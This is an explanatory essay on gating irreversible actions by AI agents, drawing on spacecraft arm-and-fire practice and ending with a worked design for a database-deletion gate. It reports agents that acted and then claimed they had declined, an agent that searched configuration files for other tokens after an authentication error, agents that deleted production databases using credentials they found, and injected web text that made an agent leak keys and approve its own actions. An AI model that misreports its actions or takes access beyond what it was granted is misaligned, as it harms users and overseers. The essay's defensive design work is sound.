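A gate would matter less if agents reliably stopped themselves. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should complete one task, while the other differs in a single detail, such as a missing tool or a contradictory instruction, that should make the agent refuse or ask a question. An agent passes only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

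The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed, but only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. They were no more careful with tasks that would change something than with requests only for information.

Liu and colleagues checked the log of tool calls as well as the agent's final message, and found that in 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took the action and then said it had declined. On tasks that would change something, the rate was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. This is probably the worst way to fail, because a user who is told that nothing happened has no reason to look for damage.

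Other agents noticed the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three attempted a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account held too little money. When the warning sign appeared partway through a task, the agent had received it in a tool's output before 74% of the failures, so showing the agent more information would not have been enough.

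The models date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But more capable models were not reliably better at stopping. Newer Claude and Gemini models had improved at it, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at completing tasks but worse at stopping.

### Telling the agent or stopping it

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured the effect of enforcement. They gave an agent a project with interdependent steps, such as buying equipment for a company. Over 44 turns, a simulated user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished ones again. The agent had to carry out each step once, after its prerequisites were complete, and repeat a step only if the user explicitly asked.

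The model and the rules stayed the same. The researchers changed only how the record of finished, blocked and cancelled steps reached the agent. These are the results for Qwen3-235B on ten-step projects, with 128 runs in each cell:

| What the agent received | Runs without a mistake | With reasoning before each turn |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist every turn | 55% | 80% |
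| A direct instruction, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% |
| The instruction, plus a gate that refused violations | 98% | 95% |

In a typical failure, the user mentioned a finished step and gave a new order number. The agent repeated the order, even though it had a checklist that marked the step as done.

The increase from 84% to 98% is less certain than it looks. The main scoring rule counted any reply containing the right codes as an order, even if the reply was a refusal. Under a second rule that allowed for this, the difference between instructing and enforcing was not statistically significant for this model. Reasoning also narrowed the gaps. There is stronger evidence that giving a model an accurate record to read is not enough.

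Enforcement also depends on the gate being right. When Zhang and colleagues put errors into the gate's record, an average of 0.8 errors per run cut success from 98% to 72%, and 6.5 per run cut it to 6%. In another test, the gate had to determine from free text whether a task was due. It blocked about 22 of a smaller model's choices per run, including 17 that were correct, and the model did worse than with no record at all. A gate is therefore most useful when a program can check its rules against reliable records, for example to see whether a payment has already gone out.

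The gate also has to notify the agent when it refuses an order. When it refused 86 orders from the smaller model without immediately notifying it, 70 of the model's replies still read as if the work was complete. When the model received a notice in the same turn, none of its 89 replies did. Spacecraft designers similarly require the craft to report every command it rejects.

### Deciding which actions to stop

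Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a Microsoft research prototype that can browse the web, run code and handle files. Its developers give each type of action one of three labels:

- **Always irreversible**, such as uploading a file. The user has to approve it.
- **Never irreversible**, such as scrolling down a page. It runs at once.
- **Maybe irreversible**, such as clicking a button. A language model acts as a judge and decides whether to ask the user.

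The "maybe" label is necessary because one click can open a menu and the next can buy a ticket. Designers can classify a spacecraft command by the function it triggers, but on a website the effect of a click depends on the page.

The developers tried 24 attacks on the system, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None worked in the normal configuration. With the protections switched off, hidden instructions made the agent send out private keys and log in to its own control page to approve its own actions. An approval step gives little protection if the agent can grant the approval itself. The guard was one of several protections, including plan approval and a sealed-off environment for the agent's programs, so the test doesn't show how much the guard contributed.

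Twelve people also tried the system for an hour each. Several wanted to approve payments, but half thought the agent should be able to add items to a shopping cart without asking.

A model judge can make mistakes, and text that an attacker planted may persuade it. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, therefore argue for a gate with no language model in it. The process has three steps:

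1. The model proposes an action from a fixed list, with its details in a fixed format.
2. A policy checker applies written rules and answers "allow" or "deny".
3. If the answer is "allow", a separate trusted program carries out the action.

A PDF might contain hidden text with instructions to email a private key to a stranger, and the model might propose the email. The checker denies the action because the content is labeled "confidential" and nobody has cleared it for release. The wording of the hidden text doesn't affect this decision, because the checker does not interpret it.

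The guarantee covers only actions the rules forbid, and only if the labels are right. An agent with permission to send emails can still send a harmful one. Bhattarai and Vu set targets, such as wrongly blocking fewer than 5% of actions, but report no measurements. Their case is convincing for a rule like "never delete the live database" but weaker for a request like "clean up old branches", where the right action depends on what the user meant.

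A learned gate can combine parts of both approaches. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B. The invoice states the amount, but also contains a line saying to send the money to account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, but must take the recipient from the user. The gate tracks the source of each piece of text and compares the proposed action with an alternative, such as refusing or paying account B. On four security tasks, none of the other defences beat it on both security and usefulness. But the gate learns from examples how to use the source of each text, so it cannot offer the guarantee of a fixed rule.

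### People who approve almost everything

When a gate asks a person for approval, the protection depends on how carefully that person reads the request. Anthropic first reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work, which suggests that they review plans more carefully than single commands.

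The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with testers getting used to approving them. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

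Adding human review to the classifier would have helped very little. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The two gates seem prone to missing the same commands, which is another case of common-cause failure.

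The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the classifier the default. But the gap is so large that the classifier probably beats an ordinary user who has clicked through dozens of prompts.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for a bad command. It also doesn't see the output of tools, where an attacker might hide instructions. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reviews those flags. Anthropic found that the two passes together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which would mean about two needless blocks in a 500-action task.

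They also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the classifier might treat that as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. The 17% is a rough figure because the sample is small, but the type of error matters more than the rate. The classifier was better at identifying destructive commands than at judging whether the user had agreed to them.

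Anthropic says the classifier has blocked serious actions inside the company. In one long session, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress. The classifier became the default for most paying individuals and teams in August 2026, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

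### What happens when the gate keeps saying no

An agent whose proposal is refused can revise it and try again, so designers have to decide how long to let it keep trying. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents a decision gate for agents such as airline assistants. The gate checks write actions, such as booking or cancelling, which change a record.

Before the agent starts work, a language model turns the company's policy into short programs and yes-or-no questions. The programs check facts in the records, such as dates and amounts. For each question, such as whether the customer confirmed the cancellation, a smaller model estimates the probability that the answer is yes. If the agent's proposed action breaks a rule, the gate discards it and returns the reason to the agent.

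The agent can revise each write action twice. If the gate rejects the first two proposals, the third goes through without a check, even if it is identical to them.

An engineer would call this failing open. A protection that fails open lets things through when it breaks or stops checking, while one that fails closed keeps blocking them. These terms come from doors and gates. An electrical relay that fails open does the opposite, because no current can cross an open circuit. Failing open is right for a must-work function, such as a fire exit that unlocks in a power cut. It is a poor choice for an irreversible action, because the gate lets the action through just after flagging a problem twice.

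The designers did it so that a faulty check could not block the agent forever. After the second refusal, the gate also tells the agent to reply to the customer and not try the action again, but that is advice, which the agent can ignore. Stopping and calling a person would also prevent an endless loop. The gates differ considerably on this point:

| Gate | What makes the decision | What happens after repeated refusals |
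|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues | A fixed label or a model judge decides whether to ask the user | The user decides each time |
| Bhattarai and Vu | Written rules, with no language model | The action stays blocked |
| *Think Before You Act* | Short programs and a small model | The next proposal runs unchecked |
| Anthropic | A model classifier in two passes | After 3 in a row or 20 in total, a person takes over, or the run ends if nobody is there |

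Claude Code's last resort is therefore the kind of manual approval that performed badly in the experiment. It may work better here because several refusals in a row are unusual and give the user a reason to pay attention.

The decision gate did improve results. On a telecoms support test, all eight models did better, and the share of tasks they solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. That gain disappeared when a different model played the customer. Results on an airline test were mixed. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, a single trial of the airline test gave these success rates:

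| Version of the gate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50% |
| Every write action refused once, without a check | 50% |
| The small model's questions only | 57% |
| The short programs only | 68% |
| The full gate | 72% |

The programs accounted for most of the effect, which fits the finding that enforcement works best on facts a computer can look up. But in another sample, 42 of 101 incorrect write actions passed all of the gate's questions. The questions covered the airline's policy, and a booking can follow the policy without being the one the customer wanted.

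### Two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover made what NASA describes as the first AI-planned drives on another world. People normally choose the waypoints, the points along the route where the rover takes up new instructions, but the AI chose them for these drives. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that the team used Claude language models that can interpret images, and gave them the same imagery and data that human planners use. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude also wrote the commands.

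The model had no direct control of the rover. Before sending any commands, engineers ran the model's plans through JPL's "digital twin", a detailed simulation of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables, Particle.news' *NASA's Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Drives on Mars* reports. The rover then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

The signal delay meant the engineers had to judge the whole route in advance. Claude Code's users also seem to be more careful with whole plans than with single commands, though they rarely have a simulator to test those plans. Two successful drives are too few to show how often JPL's checks would catch a dangerous route.

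## How far does the spacecraft model carry over to software agents?

Gunndu, a developer, sorts software agents by the four levels of spacecraft autonomy in ECSS's operability standard in the blog post *Spacecraft Don't Trust Their Own Code. Neither Should Your AI Agent*. The levels range from needing a ground command for every action to planning actions independently to reach a goal. A new agent would start at the lowest level and gain authority as it passed tests, while a separate layer of fixed rules could block an action at any level.

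Gunndu's sample code also shows how a protection can weaken when it is adapted from spacecraft to software agents. One rule blocks actions that cost more than 50 cents, but the code treats a missing cost as zero, so an action with no stated cost passes. The gate for an engine burn would have rejected that action because data was missing.

*GURU* (2026) borrows a pattern called Simplex, which engineers have applied to flight control and spacecraft autonomy. A complex component that hasn't been fully verified normally controls the system, and a decision module hands control to a simpler, verified one when the system nears the edge of its safe range. This works better for an aircraft drifting off course than for a deletion, which doesn't approach a limit gradually. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on aviation and nuclear power for ways to measure reliability, but cautions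 that these fields differ substantially from AI agents in their physical form and regulation.

These works mostly borrow layers of authority and measures of reliability. The case for borrowing arm-and-fire protections is an inference from spacecraft practice, and it rests on five premises:

1. Designers can list the irreversible actions in advance.
2. The barriers fail independently.
3. Dangerous actions are rare enough for people to review carefully.
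4. The barrier lies outside the reach of whatever it restrains.
5. Preventing the harm is cheaper than recovering from it.

### Can designers list the irreversible actions?

A spacecraft has a fixed dictionary of commands, but an agent with a shell, a text interface to the operating system, can run any program on the machine and write new ones. A rule against the usual command for deleting files won't stop a short Python script from deleting them.

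Anthropic had this problem with permission rules that let Claude Code run commands without asking the user. Its automatic mode drops the rules known to allow arbitrary code, but the company says any list of such rules will "inevitably be incomplete". Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had created a rule for shell commands, and many of those rules allowed any Python or Node program to run.

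Actions that look harmless individually can also add up to harm, as the Modern War Institute points out about autonomous military systems. An agent that is allowed to delete one customer record can delete them all by repeating the action.

The best approach for software agents is to list hazardous effects instead of commands, as ECSS does when it classifies functions. There are countless ways to write a program that deletes a database, but they all go through the database server or the disk beneath it. NHIMG, which advises on credentials for software, recommends placing the control where the irreversible step occurs. A counter there can also catch a long run of small deletions.

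The fixed list of actions that Bhattarai and Vu propose would restore something like a command dictionary, but a coding agent is much less useful without a shell. A reasonable compromise is to give the agent a full shell inside a sealed-off copy and a short list of permitted actions outside it.

Gates work on systems the owner controls. But nobody can put one on every website where an agent might post a private document, so the owner has to restrict the agent's outgoing connections instead.

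### Can one agent supply both steps?

An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy will arm the deletion and then execute it, because both steps follow from the same belief. Withholding the second credential helps only if the agent can't find one elsewhere. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens.

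A second agent is a weaker reviewer than a second person. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that agents trained on similar data probably share blind spots and can be fooled by the same malicious input. Identical copies of ordinary software also share faults, which *GURU* describes as the main common-cause concern for digital controls in nuclear plants.

Designers can still keep the two steps independent by having someone or something outside the agent take the second. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), secure hardware holds the agent's keys, and the model never receives a credential that could create new access tokens. A named person approves every high-risk action, possibly on another device. For the most serious actions, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) includes a US government control that requires approval from two authorized people, and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion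 harder.

The approval screen should get the target's name, size and last use directly from the database, so that the approvers don't all rely on the agent's own summary.

### Are dangerous actions rare enough to review?

An estimated 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible, or about 8,000 of the 998,481 tool calls sampled. This figure is rough because Anthropic had Claude label each call in isolation, so the labels would not capture harm that builds up over a sequence of calls. Some of the calls may also have come from simulations.

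Even a small share of irreversible actions can overwhelm reviewers. Suppose a company's agents run 1,000 tasks a day, each with 500 actions. At 0.8%, they take 4,000 irreversible actions a day. Reviewing each for two minutes would take 133 hours, or about 17 people working full time. The likely result is tired reviewers who approve everything, which *AI Security Priorities* calls a systemic risk.

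But most irreversible actions, such as sending a routine email to a customer, are not dangerous. If one in 100 of those 4,000 actions could do serious lasting damage, a reviewer would see 40 a day and could spend ten minutes on each. Automatic limits, such as a cap on emails per hour, could cover the rest. The premise therefore holds only if someone has first sorted the actions accurately by consequence.

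According to Anthropic, experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they interrupt it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Interrupting works for a task that is going astray, but it can't stop an action that finishes before anyone reacts.

### Is the barrier out of the agent's reach?

An open relay blocks current whatever the flight software does. An instruction in a prompt, like Lemkin's code freeze, doesn't stop an agent from acting, and it can be lost when software shortens a long conversation. Permission settings are better, but they may be stored in a file the agent can edit. Anthropic's classifier has a rule specifically against agents changing their own permission settings.

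Industrial systems offer a better model. *OperAItor* (2026) describes agents that run a simulated chemical plant with eleven protective interlocks. The agents cannot bypass the interlocks or change their limits. The interlocks also use the plant's true simulated state rather than the possibly faulty measurements that the ordinary controls receive. A real plant would need separate sensors for this. *APEXA* (2026) describes an agent at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in the United States. Five safety checks run on a server before any command reaches a motor. The developers tested the checks with four models from three companies to confirm that the protection did not depend on the model.

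A barrier outside the agent can still fail if it covers only one route. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page records that on 24 April 2026, a coding agent reportedly deleted the production database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab for the hosting company, Railway, explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine while working on something unrelated. The token covered the customer's whole account, and the agent used it to delete the storage volume.

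Railway already had a barrier against accidental deletion, a 48-hour wait before it erased a volume deleted from its dashboard. But a deletion through the API, the interface for programs, took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days earlier, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. A hardware-decoded command skips the flight software's checks in much the same way, but spacecraft designers choose that route deliberately and use it for only a few commands.

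The premise is false for a prompt, but it can be true for a gate at the resource if every route to the resource passes through that gate.

### Is prevention cheaper than recovery?

For much of what software agents do, recovery is clearly easier than it is on a spacecraft. Nobody can refit a telescope cover in deep space, but PocketOS got its data back. A database can have several copies, and restoring one may take only hours. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without consulting its classifier because users can review the changes through version control.

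This is the strongest objection to copying spacecraft practice, since a gate on every action would be a greater burden than the occasional repair. The best reply is that recovery can fail too, often at the same time as everything else. Tokar (2026) recounts in *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis* how the software company GitLab lost its production database in January 2017 while an engineer was trying to rebuild a secondary server. Several backup systems were unusable, and a snapshot that happened to be six hours old saved the company. In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups recovered only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Another agent reportedly erased months of work on a finished television season, according to Tom's Hardware's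 *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

At Railway, the call that deleted the volume also made the customer's backups look unavailable. Restoring a backup also can't reverse a payment or undo a password leak.

A delay combines some of the advantages of prevention and recovery. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models an irreversible action as an event with no duration. If the agent takes such an action at a constant average rate λ, the chance of at least one within a time T is:

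1 − e^(−λT)

At a rate of one mistake per 1,000 days, the chance of at least one in a year is about 31%. The model assumes that better monitoring can't change the rate, λ, because an alarm that sounds after the event is too late. This is too pessimistic if early warning signs let someone stop the agent first. A mandatory delay changes the action itself, by leaving time to cancel it. If people notice and cancel 95% of the mistakes during the delay, the yearly chance of one taking effect falls to about 2%.

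Delay also eases a trade-off that *Cordon* (2026) describes. Checks early in a task can block damage but have less to examine, while later ones may come too late. A delay lets people see a deletion's effects before it becomes final. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that API deletions would also wait 48 hours, and Abdelwahab says the company now delays deleting the backups as well.

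### Gating the deletion of a database

Suppose a company uses an agent to look after its databases. An illustrative design puts deleting any production database in the highest class, no matter who asks or why. The gate is part of the database service, so the dashboard, the API and scheduled jobs all go through it.

Three parties hold separate keys. The agent's key lets it request a deletion but not carry one out. The database's owner approves requests with a key on a phone. A small deletion program, with no language model in it, holds the only key that can take a database offline or erase it.

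Before requesting approval, the gate checks that nothing has connected to the database for seven days and that the service has restored a recent backup on another server and compared it with the original. The backup belongs to a different account, so a mistake that deletes the database cannot also delete the backup.

If the owner approves, the gate issues an arm token:

```
action:     delete
target:     database 7F3A (billing-old)
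backup:     copy 5521, restored and checked
requester:  maintenance agent
approver:   database owner
expires:    10 minutes after approval
uses:       1
```

A unique number identifies the target, because names can be ambiguous or change. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes a gate of this kind, called CommitGate, which checks that the evidence is genuine, still current and tied to the exact effect. It checks again at the moment of execution, while holding a lock, because an application could start using the database just after the first check.

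The deletion program then takes the database offline but keeps the data for 35 days, so anything that still depends on the database will fail while someone can still restore it. The service notifies the company's administrators, and any one of them can cancel the deletion without approval. Nobody can shorten the delay with the original token.

If information is missing, the gate blocks the command. Railway's delayed-deletion code, as published in Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, instead failed open. If a request lacked the user's identity or the reference for the change, the program deleted the volume immediately.

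Finally, the gate writes every request and decision to a log that the agent cannot alter. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) suggests recording the agent, the tool, the details of the call, the decision and the time, with a digital signature. The log cannot stop an action, but it lets people find out which barrier failed.

### A mistaken request and a legitimate one

A company stopped using a database called "billing-old" in January. Another, "billing-eu", is used only at the end of each month. On 20 May, a manager asks a software agent to delete the billing database that nobody uses. The agent checks recent connections and finds none to "billing-eu" since 30 April. A nightly health check still connects to "billing-old", so the agent wrongly picks "billing-eu" for deletion.

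The table compares this request with a correct one for "billing-old", made the same day:

| Stage | Mistaken request: billing-eu | Legitimate request: billing-old |
|---|---|---|
| Recent connections | None for 20 days, so it passes | Rejected because of the health check; passes on 28 May after an engineer turns that off |
| Backup | Restored and checked | Restored and checked |
| Approval | A busy owner approves without reading | The owner compares it with the retirement plan and approves |
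| Token | Valid for billing-eu only | Valid for billing-old only |
| Database goes offline | 20 May | 28 May |
| During the delay | The month-end job fails on 31 May, and an administrator cancels | Nothing fails |
| **Result** | **Back online on 31 May with its data intact** | **Erased on 2 July** |

The mistaken request passed both automatic checks and the human approval. Only the delay stopped it, and a 48-hour delay would have run out nine days before anyone noticed. The delay should be longer than the longest normal gap between uses. That may be impractical for a database that a company uses once a year, in which case the company has to rely on the separate backup after a shorter delay runs out.

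The legitimate request took six weeks and was rejected once. This is a nuisance, but keeping an unused database for six weeks costs little. If the law sets a deadline for deleting the data, the company has to start early and delete the backup as well.

The token would matter if hidden text in a document hijacked the agent. The agent could ask for approval to delete "billing-old" and then submit the token with the number for "billing-eu". The gate would reject the request because that number differs from the approved one.

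An agent that can edit records could still empty a database without deleting it. The service could let the agent remove up to 1,000 records an hour and send larger removals through the same gate. It could also keep a history of changes so that people can reverse smaller mistakes.

A software agent could rehearse a risky repair before making it. Yan and colleagues describe running each possible course of action in a restored copy of the environment, then carrying out only the chosen one for real. Rehearsing a repair to the billing databases would help only if the rehearsal included the month-end job.

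### Which actions to leave ungated

Most reversible actions should go ahead without approval. An agent should be able to make a backup freely, for example, but should need approval to overwrite the only good one. *MemTX* (2026) describes a system that gates only irreversible tools and measures how often it blocks actions unnecessarily. That rate is worth tracking because people tend to look for ways around a gate that interrupts them too often.

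Emergency actions also need to be fast. The government control in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response. In the billing example, cancelling a deletion, pausing the agent and revoking its key should each take one person and one step. These should be specific functions that designers have made safe to use at any time. A general power to stop programs isn't always safe, because stopping the wrong ones can destroy work in progress.

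Reading is usually harmless, but reading a credential can give an agent the authority to do damage. The agent in the PocketOS deletion was able to delete the volume because it had read a token from a file. Tokens like that should be stored where agents cannot read them.
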